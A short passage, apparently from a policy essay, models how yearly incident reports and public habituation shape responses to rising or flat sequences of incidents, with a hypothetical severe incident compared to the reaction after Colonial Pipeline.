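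Yearly incident reports could also create pressure. A report that only counted incidents would show four a year in both sequences, but one that also graded severity would show within the first year that severity was rising in one of them. In the flat sequence, the graded report would show officials that the problem was no worse but that nobody had fixed it.

The flat sequence could also affect the response to a catastrophe. Suppose an incident with a severity of 500 points came after the five moderate ones. If people's habituation carried over completely, the response would be 164 points, about two thirds weaker than without the earlier incidents. But people might react as strongly as if those incidents had never happened, as Americans seemed to after Colonial Pipeline. The response would then be the full 500 points, and any reporting laws or draft agreements the moderate incidents had prompted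 would be ready to use.
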